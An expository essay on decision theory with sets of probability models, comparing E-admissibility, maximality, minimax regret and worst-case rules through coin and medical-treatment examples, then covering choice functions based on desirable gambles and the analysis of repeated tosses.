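An option is E-admissible if some model in M makes it best. Upper expectations can settle whether M contains a model with a given property, whatever M is, only if the models without that property form a convex set. With two options, the models under which an option is not best do form a convex set, because the models under which g beats f lie on one side of a flat surface. With three options they may not. The sure payment of 0.6 is not best when the chance of heads is below 0.4 or above 0.6, and a mixture of a coin from each range can have a chance of heads between those values.

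Bradley notes in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that maximality and E-admissibility differ essentially in the order of two quantifiers. Under maximality, an option is admissible if, for each rival, it does at least as well under some model, which can differ from rival to rival. E-admissibility requires a single model under which the option does at least as well as every rival. The sure payment beats the bet on heads under coin A and the bet on tails under coin B, but it doesn't beat both bets under either coin.

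Maximality and E-admissibility keep the same options if the model set is closed and convex and the menu contains every randomized choice among its options, such as tossing a fair coin to decide which side to bet on. Schervish and colleagues credit Peter Walley with the proof. Adding the mixtures of A and B to {A, B} does not change which options maximality keeps, so applying maximality to {A, B} with such a menu gives the same result as applying E-admissibility to the convex hull of {A, B}.

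Another well-known rule, *minimax regret*, chooses the option whose largest regret over all models in the set is smallest. The regret of f under P is the highest expected payoff on the menu under P minus the expected payoff of f. In the example, each bet has a regret of 0.6 under one of the coins, while the sure payment has a regret of at most 0.2, so the rule chooses the sure payment.

This looks as if it might depend on the separate models, because the best option changes from one model to the next. For a fixed menu it does not. The regret of f under P is the largest value of E_P(g − f) over all options g on the menu. Taking the largest value over models as well, and swapping the order of the two steps, gives

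largest regret of f = max U_M(g − f), over all g on the menu.

This formula contains only upper expectations, so minimax regret gives the same answer for a set and its hull.

Kyburg and Pittarelli describe Leonard Savage's version of the same rule, for groups whose members agree about payoffs but disagree about probabilities. They use it to criticize averaging opinions. In their example with three members, an average that gives one member a weight of 3/4 favours an action that the group rule rejects. This is a good objection to picking one average and acting on it, but not to using the whole hull, since the group rule would choose the same action from the hull as from the three separate opinions.

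### A menu for every model

The sure payment of 0.6 shows that E-admissibility can distinguish {A, B} from its hull. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove the much stronger result that, on a finite outcome space, any two different sets of models, of any shape, lead to different admissible options on some finite menu. Levi meant his rule for convex sets, and Seidenfeld and colleagues call its extension to arbitrary sets *coherent choice*. Here, E-admissibility refers to both.

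For each target model p, they construct a menu that tests whether p belongs to the set. Let m be the smallest non-zero probability that p gives to any outcome. The menu contains:

- a sure payment of m;
- for each outcome with positive probability under p, a bet that pays m divided by that probability if the outcome occurs, and nothing otherwise;
- for each outcome with probability zero under p, a bet that pays 1 if the outcome occurs and m otherwise.

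Every option on this menu has expected payoff m under p. If p is in the model set, they all tie for best under p, so E-admissibility rejects none of them.

Let q be any other model. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so some outcome j is more likely under q than under p. If p gives that outcome a positive probability p_j, the bet on it has expected payoff q_j·m/p_j under q, which is more than m. If p gives it probability zero, the expected payoff is q_j + (1 − q_j)m, which is more than m when m is below 1. Some bet therefore beats the sure payment under every model other than p, so the sure payment is admissible exactly when p is in the set.

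The remaining case is m = 1, where p gives one outcome probability 1. The bet on that outcome pays 1 if it occurs and nothing otherwise, so it is worth less than the sure payment of 1 under every model except p. E-admissibility therefore rules out the bet unless p is in the set.

If a model p belongs to only one of two sets, the menu for p distinguishes them. The choice rule rejects nothing from that menu under the set that contains p, and it rejects at least one option under the other set.

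For the fair coin, p gives both outcomes probability 0.5, so m is 0.5. The menu consists of a sure payment of 0.5, a bet that pays 1 on heads, and a bet that pays 1 on tails. All three are worth 0.5 under the fair coin. The bet on tails is worth 0.8 under A, and the bet on heads is worth 0.8 under B. So someone who holds "A or B" rejects the sure payment, while someone who holds the whole interval can accept it.

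The set {0.2, 0.37, 0.8} has the same upper expectations as both. To test for its middle member, the menu offers a sure payment of 0.37, a bet that pays 1 on heads, and a bet that pays 0.37/0.63, or about 0.59, on tails. All three are worth 0.37 when the chance of heads is 0.37. Under A the bet on tails is worth about 0.47, and under B the bet on heads is worth 0.8. Two menus are enough to distinguish the three sets:

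| Possible chances of heads | Is a sure 0.5 admissible? | Is a sure 0.37 admissible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.8 | No | No |
| 0.2, 0.37 or 0.8 | No | Yes |
| Anything from 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes |

This doesn't contradict the correspondence theorem, which is about the value of one gamble at a time. Together, A and B rule out the sure payment of 0.5, but neither does so alone, since each is worth only 0.2 under one of the coins. This supports only the weaker judgment that at least one of the two bets is better than the payment, and judgments of this kind have their own logic.

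The theorem also applies to convex sets that maximality does not distinguish. Schervish and colleagues construct two convex sets of distributions over three outcomes that differ in a single boundary point. Maximality keeps the same options for both sets on every menu, while E-admissibility keeps different options on at least one.

However, these menus are a fragile way to find out what someone believes, because a small error in the payoffs could reverse the answer. Each menu tests for a single model, and the sure payment is best only if the chance of heads is exactly the target value. A larger sure payment, such as 0.6, works better for detecting a range of missing mixtures.

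### Letting the weather choose a treatment

Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in which the difference between a set and its hull matters in practice. A doctor must choose between two treatments for a patient who may be allergic. Treatment 1 works only if the patient is not allergic, and treatment 2 works only if the patient is. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. The doctor can also choose by the weather, giving treatment 2 if it is sunny and treatment 1 if it is cloudy, which reduces the payoff by 0.01.

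Two medical experts disagree about the chance that a patient has an allergy and the chance of sun. Expert 1 puts them at 0.4 and 0.2, and Expert 2 puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both are sure that the allergy and the weather are independent, so each finds the probability of a combination by multiplying the probabilities of its parts.

| State | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Weather decides | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Even mixture |
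|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic, sunny | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Allergic, cloudy | 0 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Not allergic, sunny | 1 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Not allergic, cloudy | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

For expert 1, treatment 1 succeeds with probability 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.60 and treatment 2 with probability 0.40. The weather plan succeeds if the patient is allergic and it is sunny, or not allergic and it is cloudy. This has probability 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.56, which leaves 0.55 after the fee. The same calculation gives the other columns.

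| Option | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Weather decides | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Each expert thinks the doctor should give one of the treatments outright rather than pay to let the weather decide, so E-admissibility rejects the weather plan if the model set contains only the two experts' distributions. If the set is expanded to its convex hull, the plan becomes E-admissible. It is worth 0.55 under every mixture of the two distributions, and both ordinary treatments are worth less than that whenever expert 1's weight is between 1/4 and 3/4.

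The mixtures favour the plan because they make the weather informative about the allergy. Under the even mixture, the chance of an allergy is 0.56 on a sunny day and 0.44 on a cloudy one, although both experts think the allergy doesn't depend on the weather.

The other three rules do not change their answers when the hull replaces the two opinions:

| Rule | Two experts | Hull |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | Weather decides | Weather decides |
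| Minimax regret | Weather decides | Weather decides |
| Maximality | All three options | All three options |
| E-admissibility | Treatments 1 and 2 | All three options |

The worst-case rule compares 0.55 with 0.40 and 0.40, and these numbers are the same for both sets. A doctor who keeps the two opinions separate but applies this rule will still choose the weather plan. Keeping the original set helps only if the decision rule uses the extra information.

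From a cautious point of view, the worst-case rule's choice is reasonable because it hedges against picking the wrong expert. If the doctor chose the treatment by tossing a fair coin, each expert would put the chance of success at 0.50. Choosing by the weather does better because the experts also disagree about the weather. If expert 1 is right, it is probably cloudy and the plan probably selects treatment 1, which is better for a patient who is probably not allergic. If expert 2 is right, it is probably sunny and the plan probably selects treatment 2.

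Levi's full theory applies E-admissibility first and can then use the worst-case rule to choose among the surviving options. For the hull, all three options survive, and the weather plan has the highest worst-case value, 0.55. For the two separate opinions, only the ordinary treatments survive, and they tie at 0.40. So if the doctor has to commit to a complete plan in advance, taking the hull leads to recommending a plan that both experts reject.

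### Must a rational set of opinions be convex?

In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, Levi treats the convexity of a set of distributions as one of the minimal requirements on probability judgment, along with coherence. His reason for using sets has to do with changing one's mind. Suppose someone with definite probabilities meets a serious challenge from someone with different ones. Moving directly from one distribution to the other would assume the answer to the question in dispute. A fair inquiry has to start from a position that rules out neither, just as someone who takes a challenge to a belief seriously first suspends judgment about it. For probabilities, this means a state in which more than one distribution is permissible.

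This argument shows only that both of the original distributions must remain. Convexity requires the further premise that their mixtures are also in contention. Kyburg and Pittarelli report that Levi regards every member of the hull as a permissible resolution of the conflict between the original distributions. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* describes convex Bayesianism, the view that rational opinion takes the form of a convex set, in the same terms. If two doctors put the chance of an allergy at 0.4 and 0.6, they might well settle on 0.5. A state of suspended judgment that allowed 0.4 and 0.6 but not 0.5 would exclude that compromise before they began their discussion.

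The premise is most convincing for a single event. Levi considers an urn with either 90 red balls, 1 white and 9 blue, or 80 red, 1 white and 19 blue, and represents opinion about one draw by the convex hull of the two distributions. The hull includes a probability of 0.85 for red, although neither composition has 85 red balls. That probability is right for someone who thinks the two compositions are equally likely, and if no information favours either one, any other weights seem just as permissible.

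The main objection is that people can agree about independence while disagreeing about probabilities. Kyburg and Pittarelli cite Richard Jeffrey, who pointed out in 1987 that mixing can destroy independence. The two medical experts, for example, disagree about the allergy and about the weather and agree only that the two are independent, but every strict mixture in the hull makes them dependent.

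The doctors could reach a compromise that respects their agreement by settling on a 0.5 chance of an allergy and a 0.5 chance of sun, and treating the two as independent. Each of the four states would then have probability 0.25. This distribution is not in the hull of the two opinions. The only distribution in the hull that gives an allergy a chance of 0.5 is the even mixture, which gives two states probability 0.28 and the other two 0.22. So taking the hull admits compromises that neither doctor would want and leaves out one that both could accept.

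More generally, the doctors could allow any chance a of an allergy from 0.4 to 0.6 and any chance s of sun from 0.2 to 0.8, always with independence. That set isn't convex, but it contains many intermediate opinions. The weather plan succeeds with probability sa + (1 − s)(1 − a), a weighted average of the two treatments' success rates. It can't succeed more often than the better treatment, and it also costs 0.01, so it is not E-admissible for this set. Levi's point that inquiry should leave room for compromise is therefore compatible with rejecting convexity.

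Kyburg and Pittarelli add that taking the hull makes people needlessly indecisive. Every option E-admissible for a set is also E-admissible for its hull, but more options may be E-admissible for the hull. In their three-state example, one action falls short of the best by about 0.81 under one distribution and by about 0.19 under the other, yet is best under the even mixture.

They also have a betting argument. An agent thinks that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere from 0.1 to 0.5 and that two tosses are independent. For a chance of 0.1 the probability of two heads is 0.01, and for a chance of 0.5 it is 0.25. The even mixture of these two distributions gives two heads a probability of 0.13, and heads followed by tails a probability of 0.17. Suppose the agent posts odds based on the mixture. An opponent sells him a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and buys one from him for $25.50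 that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. Both prices are fair under the mixture. But if the chance of heads is p, the opponent's expected gain in dollars is

−250p² + 150p − 12.5.

This is zero when p is 0.1 or 0.5 and positive in between, with a maximum of $10 at p = 0.3. Kyburg and Pittarelli call the agent "booked in expectation", by analogy with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

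The analogy is weaker than it sounds. The agent's loss isn't certain, since he wins $112.50 if the coin lands heads twice. He also breaks even on average at 0.1 and at 0.5, so he doesn't have an expected loss under every model he considers possible. A collection of bets that is fair under a mixture of two models cannot have a negative expected value under both, because its expected value under the mixture is a weighted average of the two. An opponent can guarantee an expected profit of some fixed size under every model only if the agent's odds lie outside the closed convex hull. The separating gamble from the correspondence theorem then provides the bet. The argument does show that posting the mixture's odds is a poor policy for someone who takes the chances between 0.1 and 0.5 seriously, but not that the mixture is irrational for someone who thinks the chance is 0.1 or 0.5 and finds the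 two equally likely.

One answer to the objection from independence is to change what independence means for a convex set. Several definitions that are equivalent for a single distribution differ for sets, and *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* (2013) studies them for sets with finitely many corners. One of them, strong independence, requires independence only at the corners of a set. The hull of the two experts' opinions satisfies it, because its corners are those two opinions. But the weather plan is still E-admissible for the hull, so this definition preserves the claim of independence without changing the decision.

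Another answer is that the weather might be relevant after all. Suppose the doctor believes one of the experts is right about everything but doesn't know which. Sun is four times as likely if expert 2 is right as if expert 1 is, so a sunny day is evidence for expert 2 and hence for an allergy. The experts' shared judgment is then that the allergy and the weather are independent given who is right, and every mixture respects that judgment. On this reading the hull is correct and the fee may be worth paying. But this reading assumes that whoever is right about the patient is also right about the weather. If an expert can be right about one and wrong about the other, a sunny day is no evidence about who is right about the patient, unless the doctor has reason to think the two kinds of expertise go together.

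Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that the example is limited to a single choice among complete plans. If the doctor can instead treat the patient at once or pay to see the weather and then decide, they would reject paying whether or not the set is convex, and they believe Levi would too. After a sunny day the experts still put the chance of an allergy at 0.4 and 0.6, so the hull allows the same range as before, both treatments remain admissible, and nothing commits the doctor to following the plan. This helps Levi only when the doctor can't commit to a plan in advance. A hospital that writes the plan into a protocol, or a programmer who writes it into software, makes a single choice among complete plans.

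Levi co-authored the paper by Schervish and colleagues, which assumes convex sets and fixed payoffs, a setting in which it treats convexity as uncontroversial. A footnote says that the general question is disputed and refers to a rebuttal that Levi published in 1999. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's theorem, proved without Levi, drops convexity in that same setting, but considers choices among three or more options. When people only compare options in pairs, closed sets with the same convex hull lead to the same choices, so the behavioural view, on which a set represents dispositions to bet, gives no reason to distinguish them. The theorem shows that dispositions to choose from longer menus can distinguish them, provided that people ought to choose by E-admissibility.

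Bradley objects that, under E-admissibility, an option can be admissible against each of two rivals separately but not against both together. For someone who holds "A or B", the sure payment of 0.6 is admissible when the only alternative is the bet on heads, and also when the only alternative is the bet on tails, but not when both bets are available. Bradley thinks a reasonable rule should keep such an option, as maximality does. The example is awkward for E-admissibility, which tells a cautious person to give up a sure 0.6 for a bet that may be worth only 0.2. Randomizing between the bets doesn't help. Betting on heads with probability x is worth 0.8 − 0.6x under A and 0.2 + 0.6x under B, and these average 0.5, so they can't both exceed 0.6.

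E-admissibility is easier to defend when the sure payment is smaller. A sure 0.4, for example, is not the best option for any chance of heads. By a theorem David Pearce published in 1984, an option that is not best under any distribution is worse, in every outcome, than some randomized choice among the options on the menu. Here such a choice is to toss a fair coin to decide which side to bet on, which gives a 0.5 chance of winning however the other coin lands. Maximality keeps the sure 0.4 unless the randomized choice is itself on the menu. Seidenfeld and colleagues make it an axiom that an option which is unacceptable when randomizing is allowed is also unacceptable when it isn't. Bradley finds this odd, because he thinks options that are not on offer should not count against one that is. His position is hard to maintain in practice, because anyone with a coin can randomize. But the axiom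 doesn't settle the case of the sure 0.6, which no randomized choice beats under both coins. E-admissibility rejects that payment only because the set of models leaves out the mixtures under which it would be best.

The worst-case rule, which ignores missing mixtures, has a different fault. Bradley gives an example with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Option c pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and option d pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. The worst-case rule prefers d, whose expected payoff can't fall below £2. Now suppose a fair die is also rolled. If it lands odd, the chosen option pays as before. If it lands even, the chooser gets £6 on tails and nothing on heads, whichever option she picked. Averaged over the die, c is worth £5 on heads and £3 on tails, and d is worth £1 on heads and £7 on tails. (Bradley prints £4 for the last figure, which leaves out the £3 from the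 even throws, but the omission doesn't affect the result.) The rule now prefers c, although the change affects both options equally. E-admissibility never reverses a preference like this, because adding the same gamble to every option doesn't change which of them is best under any given model.

Bradley concludes that every rule that rejects more options than maximality has such faults, and that maximality is best seen as a minimum requirement. On that view, rational choice only requires avoiding any option that a single rival beats under every model, and the hull is enough to check this. Someone who also wants to rule out the weather plan because both experts reject it needs the original set and a rule, such as E-admissibility, that applies each model separately.

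## Stating "one or the other" in a theory of choice

When the doctor rejects the weather plan, she judges that at least one of the two ordinary treatments is better, but she cannot tell which. Under E-admissibility, that judgment follows from separate models. One can also start from such judgments, without any probabilities, and ask what rules they obey and which models they correspond to. The theory that does this grew out of a simpler one, in which people judge gambles one at a time.

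### Desirable gambles

A gamble is *desirable* for someone if she strictly prefers it to not gambling at all. De Bock and de Cooman (2018), in *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions*, state three rules for a rational person's desirable gambles:

- The gamble that always pays zero is not desirable.
- A gamble that never loses and sometimes wins is desirable.
- If u and v are desirable, so is λu + μv, where λ and μ are non-negative numbers that are not both zero.

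She prefers u to v when u − v is desirable, because she would then want to trade v for u. The set of her desirable gambles therefore records all her comparisons between pairs of options.

A gamble (h, t) on a coin pays h on heads and t on tails. Someone who believes the coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8 finds a gamble desirable if its expected value is positive under both models. She therefore finds the same gambles desirable as someone who allows any chance from 0.2 to 0.8.

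### A coin with two identical sides

*Modelling Indifference with Choice Functions*, by Van Camp, de Cooman and colleagues, gives the extreme example of a coin with either two heads or two tails. If it has two heads, every gamble with h > 0 is desirable, however much it loses on tails, and if it has two tails, every gamble with t > 0 is desirable. In both cases the second rule adds the gambles that never lose and sometimes win, such as (0, 1) for the coin with two heads.

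Someone who doesn't know which coin it is can't accept all the gambles from both cases. The gamble (1, −5) is desirable if the coin has two heads, and (−5, 1) if it has two tails. If they accepted both, the third rule would make the sum, (−4, −4), desirable too. Adding the desirable gamble (4, 4) gives zero, which contradicts the first rule.

She could instead accept only the gambles that are desirable in both cases. But a gamble that loses on tails is not desirable if the coin has two tails, and one that loses on heads is not desirable if it has two heads. This leaves only the gambles that never lose and sometimes win, which everyone accepts, including someone who knows nothing about the coin.

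Treating the coin as fair doesn't help either. The gamble (2, −1) would then be desirable, although it is certain to lose if the coin has two tails. Van Camp and colleagues conclude that no set of desirable gambles expresses the belief. The belief allows only two models, one where the chance of heads is 0 and one where it is 1, but their convex hull contains every possible coin.

### Accepting a set without choosing a member

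The solution that De Bock and de Cooman propose is to let people accept sets of gambles. An *option set* is a finite set of gambles, and a person accepts it if she judges that at least one member is desirable, whether or not she knows which. Let K be the collection of all the option sets she accepts. The fuller treatment by De Bock and de Cooman (2019), in *Interpreting, Axiomatising and Representing Coherent Choice Functions in Terms of Desirability*, requires K to satisfy these axioms:

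- K does not contain {0}, the set whose only member is the zero gamble. If K contains a set, it also contains that set without the zero gamble.
- K contains {u} for every gamble u that never loses and sometimes wins.
- If K contains a set, it contains every larger finite set.
- Suppose K contains A₁ and A₂. For each pair of a gamble u from A₁ and a gamble v from A₂, choose a combination λu + μv as in the third rule above. The weights may differ from pair to pair. K then also contains the set of all the chosen combinations.

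The last axiom is the most important. A₁ and A₂ each contain a desirable gamble. Whichever two gambles these are, the new set includes a combination of them, and that combination is desirable.

For the coin with identical sides, K contains the pair {(1, −c), (−c, 1)} for every positive number c. If the coin has two heads, the first gamble wins 1 for certain, and if it has two tails, the second does. Now suppose the person also finds (−1, 1000) desirable, which means that she would risk 1 on heads to win 1000 on tails. The axioms have a surprising consequence:

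1. K contains {(1, −1000), (−1000, 1)}, from the belief about the coin, and {(−1, 1000)}.
2. Add (−1, 1000) to the first member of the pair, which gives (0, 0), and leave the second member as it is. By the combination axiom, K contains {(0, 0), (−1000, 1)}.
3. Remove the zero gamble. K contains {(−1000, 1)}.

So she must be willing to risk 1000 on heads to win 1 on tails. The same steps work for any larger stake, so a bet on tails at very long odds commits her to betting on tails at any odds. This is the familiar inference from "P or Q" and "not P" to "Q". Finding (−1, 1000) desirable means preferring it whichever coin it is, and it loses for certain if the coin has two heads, so she must have ruled that case out. (Someone who thinks the two types are equally likely would also take the bet, but she has added weights that the original belief lacks.)

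For the coin whose chance of heads is 0.2 or 0.8, the pair {(1, −3), (−3, 1)} is enough. If the chance of heads is p, the expected values are 4p − 3 and 1 − 4p, so one of them is positive exactly when p is above 0.75 or below 0.25. Anyone who accepts this pair holds that the coin is biased, which a verifier with only upper expectations could not certify.

The pair (1, −3) and (−3, 1) also determines a choice. A person rejects option u from a menu if K contains the set of differences v − u for the other options v on the menu. Suppose a menu has a bet on heads, a bet on tails and a sure payment of 0.6. Subtracting the sure payment from the two bets gives (0.4, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.4). These equal 0.25 × (1, −3) + 0.15 × (1, 1) and 0.25 × (−3, 1) + 0.15 × (1, 1), so K contains the set of both. She therefore rejects the sure payment, which E-admissibility also rules out.

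No collection K can represent the worst-case rule, because K depends only on differences between options. Van Camp and colleagues point out that the worst-case rule depends on more than those differences.

Option sets can describe a set of models with a gap in it. Judging a single gamble desirable rules out every model on one side of a flat surface, so the models left after any number of such judgments form a convex set. Accepting an option set rules out only the models under which no member has a positive expected value, and these may lie between models that remain. For example, accepting {(1, −1), (−1, 1)} rules out only the fair coin.

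### From option sets back to models

The main theorem about these collections is that K satisfies the axioms exactly when it comes from a non-empty family of ordinary desirability models, which are sets of desirable gambles that obey the three rules. K contains an option set if and only if every model in the family includes at least one of the set's options. For the coin with identical sides, the family has two models, one containing the gambles that are desirable if the coin has two heads and the other containing those that are desirable if it has two tails. The person rejects an option if, under each model in the family, some other option is better, and the better option can differ between models. This has the structure of E-admissibility, but the theorem assumes no probabilities.

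Every family of ordinary models gives a collection that satisfies the axioms, because each model satisfies them and they still hold for the option sets that all the models accept. The harder half of the theorem is the converse, that every collection satisfying the axioms comes from such a family. A judgment with an "or" in it therefore always amounts to uncertainty about which "or"-free model is right.

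De Bock and de Cooman also give a test for whether K contains any real "or". K contains none if every accepted set with two or more members has a member that can be removed to leave a set that is still accepted. The coin belief fails this test because K contains {(1, −1), (−1, 1)} but neither {(1, −1)} nor {(−1, 1)}.

Two further axioms lead from desirability to probability. One of them, the *Archimedean* axiom, requires that if K contains a set, it also contains that set with some small positive amount subtracted from every member. This excludes preferences too slight for real numbers to measure. Each model in the family can then be a lower expectation, so K corresponds to a closed family of credal sets. Maximality is the special case in which the family has one member.

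Under the *mixing* axiom, an accepted set remains accepted after one removes members that are positive combinations of the others. Van Camp and colleagues use the gambles u = (1, −1/4) and v = (−1/4, 1) for a related purpose. Their sum is (3/4, 3/4), which always wins, so everyone accepts {u, v, u + v}. By the mixing axiom, everyone must then accept {u, v}. This is sensible with probabilities, because if u + v has a positive expected value, so does at least one of u and v. But someone who knows nothing about the coin and chooses by maximality accepts neither gamble nor the pair, since each gamble loses on one side of the coin.

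With both axioms, K corresponds to a closed set of probability distributions, not necessarily convex, and the person chooses by E-admissibility. Deriving E-admissibility from the axioms therefore depends on mixing, which resembles the principle about randomized choices that Bradley questions. The Archimedean axiom seems less contentious, although this version makes the set closed. *Coherent and Archimedean Choice in General Banach Spaces* (de Cooman, 2020) uses a revised axiom and extends the theory to options other than gambles, such as measurements on a quantum system.

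The result also explains why "the set of probabilities" can be ambiguous. The one-member sets in K determine a closed convex set of models, while all the sets in K together determine a possibly smaller set of models, which need not be convex. For the coin, the first is the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 and the second contains only the endpoints. De Bock and de Cooman warn against confusing the two.

### Paying to consult an irrelevant event

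Seidenfeld's weather example suggests defining irrelevance in terms of choice. If an event E is irrelevant to F, it should never be reasonable to pay a fee, however small, to choose between two gambles that depend only on F according to whether E occurs. De Bock and de Cooman (2021) work out what follows from this requirement in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*.

Rejecting the paid plan means judging that at least one of the two gambles is better than it. Both medical experts make this judgment, since each prefers one of the treatments to the plan. But they prefer different treatments, so a rule that uses a single lower expectation, such as maximality, cannot reject the plan.

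De Bock and de Cooman prove that this happens in general. A single lower expectation satisfies the requirement only if the person either is practically certain whether E occurs or has a precise probability for F. With a single probability distribution, the requirement is equivalent to ordinary independence. They then consider a person whose K satisfies the Archimedean axiom but not necessarily mixing. If she would bet both on and against E at some positive rate, and E is irrelevant to F in Seidenfeld's sense, every model in her family gives F a precise probability. Her choices among gambles on F must therefore follow E-admissibility.

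In their example, someone who thinks a single coin toss in Ghent has no bearing on whether Seidenfeld will eat pickled herring for breakfast must use E-admissibility for all bets about that breakfast.

They suspect the requirement is too strong, and at least one of them isn't convinced by it. If a person can't compare two gambles, why must she prefer one of them to a plan that combines them? One could reply that the fee gains her nothing whichever model is right, but someone who finds this persuasive is already evaluating options one model at a time, as E-admissibility does. The theorem shows how much evaluating options this way commits her to, but it gives a defender of maximality little reason to start doing so.

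### Sets of sets, and weights on models

Sarah Moss, in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), takes the content of a belief to be a set of probability distributions. The content of the belief that a coin has two identical sides is then a set of two distributions, one giving heads probability 1 and the other giving it probability 0. A set of such sets represents all of a person's beliefs. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Jason Konek, in *Believing Probabilistic Contents* (2020), argue that this framework is at least as expressive as sets of desirable gambles and choice functions.

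If we use expected values, accepting an option set amounts to holding a belief about probabilities. For example, accepting {(1, −3), (−3, 1)} amounts to believing that the chance of heads is below 0.25 or above 0.75. Each belief can contain an "or", and the person holds all her beliefs at once. If she has finitely many, the models that satisfy all of them form one set, which need not be convex, and listing the beliefs separately adds nothing. If she has infinitely many, listing them separately can add something. She might believe that the chance of heads is positive and, for every positive whole number n, that it is below 1/n. Any finite number of these beliefs are compatible, but no single distribution satisfies them all. So a set of beliefs can describe an event that is possible but has a probability below every positive number, which a set of ordinary distributions cannot.

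Another way to keep the alternatives separate is to give each model a probability. With weight w on the coin whose chance of heads is 0.2 and 1 − w on the other, "the coin is biased" has probability 1, whereas the mixture alone is a single coin with a chance of heads in between. However, the weights also determine the person's choice. With equal weights, the person takes the sure payment of 0.6, although for each coin one of the bets is better.

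If a factory's records show what share of its coins are of each type, a distribution over models is the right and simplest representation. If nothing is known about the proportions, "one or the other" doesn't specify the weights. Allowing every weight from 0 to 1 doesn't avoid the problem, because for a single toss it produces every mixture of the models, and these mixtures form the convex hull.

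### The cost of inference

In practice people state only some of their judgments and want to know what follows from them. The *natural extension* of these judgments is the smallest collection K that contains the stated option sets and satisfies the axioms. De Bock and de Cooman show that it exists unless the stated option sets include the empty set, or the combination axiom produces {0} from the stated sets and the gambles that never lose and sometimes win. *Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical* (2020) starts from a record of choices and reduces two tasks, checking their consistency and extending them to new menus, to testing whether a given option set belongs to the natural extension.

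The representation theorem suggests a way to test whether a new option set follows from the stated ones. The test considers every way of selecting one gamble from each stated set, as a guess about which member is desirable, and discards any selection whose gambles lead to a contradiction. The new set follows if every remaining selection makes at least one of its members desirable. For example, suppose someone accepts {(1, −3), (−3, 1)} and finds (−1, 3) desirable. Selecting (1, −3) leads to a contradiction because (1, −3) and (−1, 3) add up to zero. This leaves only the selection with (−3, 1), so {(−3, 1)} follows.

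Each check is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly, but the number of selections doubles with every pair of gambles. Thirty pairs give about a billion selections. Ordinary desirable gambles require only one selection, however many of them there are. An algorithm can save work by abandoning a partial selection as soon as it becomes contradictory, but that helps little if few contradictions arise.

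With the mixing and Archimedean axioms, one can search the space of models instead. The models that give a particular gamble an expected value of zero form a flat surface, and within each region between these surfaces, the sign of every gamble's expected value stays the same. With three outcomes the surfaces are lines, and the 40 gambles in twenty pairs divide the models into at most 821 regions, plus the edges and corners between them. With ten outcomes the number of regions can exceed 370 million, so checking the million selections takes less computation. Keeping the "or" therefore requires a lot of computation only when there are many outcomes and many such judgments.

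## Repeated observations of one unknown model

On a single toss, telling "A or B" apart from its hull takes a menu of at least three options, or a judgment with an "or" in it. With two tosses of the same coin, a single bet that pays 1 if the tosses differ is enough. If the chance of heads is p, the tosses differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.32 for both A (p = 0.2) and B (p = 0.8), but 0.5 for a fair coin. Someone who is certain that the coin is A or B should refuse to pay 0.40 for the bet, but someone who thinks the chance of heads could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 can't rule out that 0.40 is a good price.

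### One coin throughout, or a coin that can change

These numbers assume that both tosses use the same coin. This is *static uncertainty*, where one unknown model from the set holds at every step. Under *dynamic uncertainty*, the model may change within the set from step to step, as when somebody can swap the coins between tosses. If A is tossed first and B second, the outcomes differ with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68.

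| Coins used | Two heads | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads | Two tails | Tosses differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A both times | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| B both times | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| A, then B | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| B, then A | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Fair coin both times | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Under static uncertainty, the only possible models of the two tosses are "A both times" and "B both times". Their even mixture describes drawing one of the two coins at random and tossing it twice. It gives two heads probability 0.34, two tails 0.34, and each of the other results 0.16, so the tosses still differ with probability 0.32. Each toss on its own lands heads half the time, as with a fair coin, but the tosses are not independent. Heads on the first toss is evidence for B, so the chance of heads on the second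 rises to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68.

Under dynamic uncertainty, all four pairs of coins are possible, and "fair coin both times" is their even mixture, since every column of the table averages to 0.25 over those four rows. More generally, if the first toss uses A with probability λ and the second independently uses A with probability μ, the result is a mixture of the four pairs with weights λμ, λ(1 − μ), (1 − λ)μ and (1 − λ)(1 − μ). Any sequence of models from the hull is likewise a mixture of sequences of models from M, and adding mixtures to a set never raises an upper expectation. So if the coin can be swapped between tosses, replacing the set by its hull changes no upper expectation, for any number of tosses and any payoff.

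The person who swaps the coins may also see the first result before choosing the second coin. She can then raise the probability that the tosses differ to 0.8 by using A after heads and B after tails.

### Recovering the set from two draws

The bet on a difference separates {A, B} from the whole interval. A family of similar gambles on two independent draws separates any two model sets, apart from missing limits. Take a candidate model q and ask whether it belongs to M. Draw two outcomes x and y from the same unknown model, and consider the gamble

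G_q(x, y) = 2q(x) − 1[x = y] − Σ q(z)², summed over all outcomes z,

where 1[x = y] is 1 if the two outcomes are the same and 0 otherwise. If the true model is P, the average of 2q(x) is 2Σ P(z)q(z), and the two draws match with probability Σ P(z)². The expected value of the gamble is therefore

2Σ P(z)q(z) − Σ P(z)² − Σ q(z)² = −Σ (P(z) − q(z))²,

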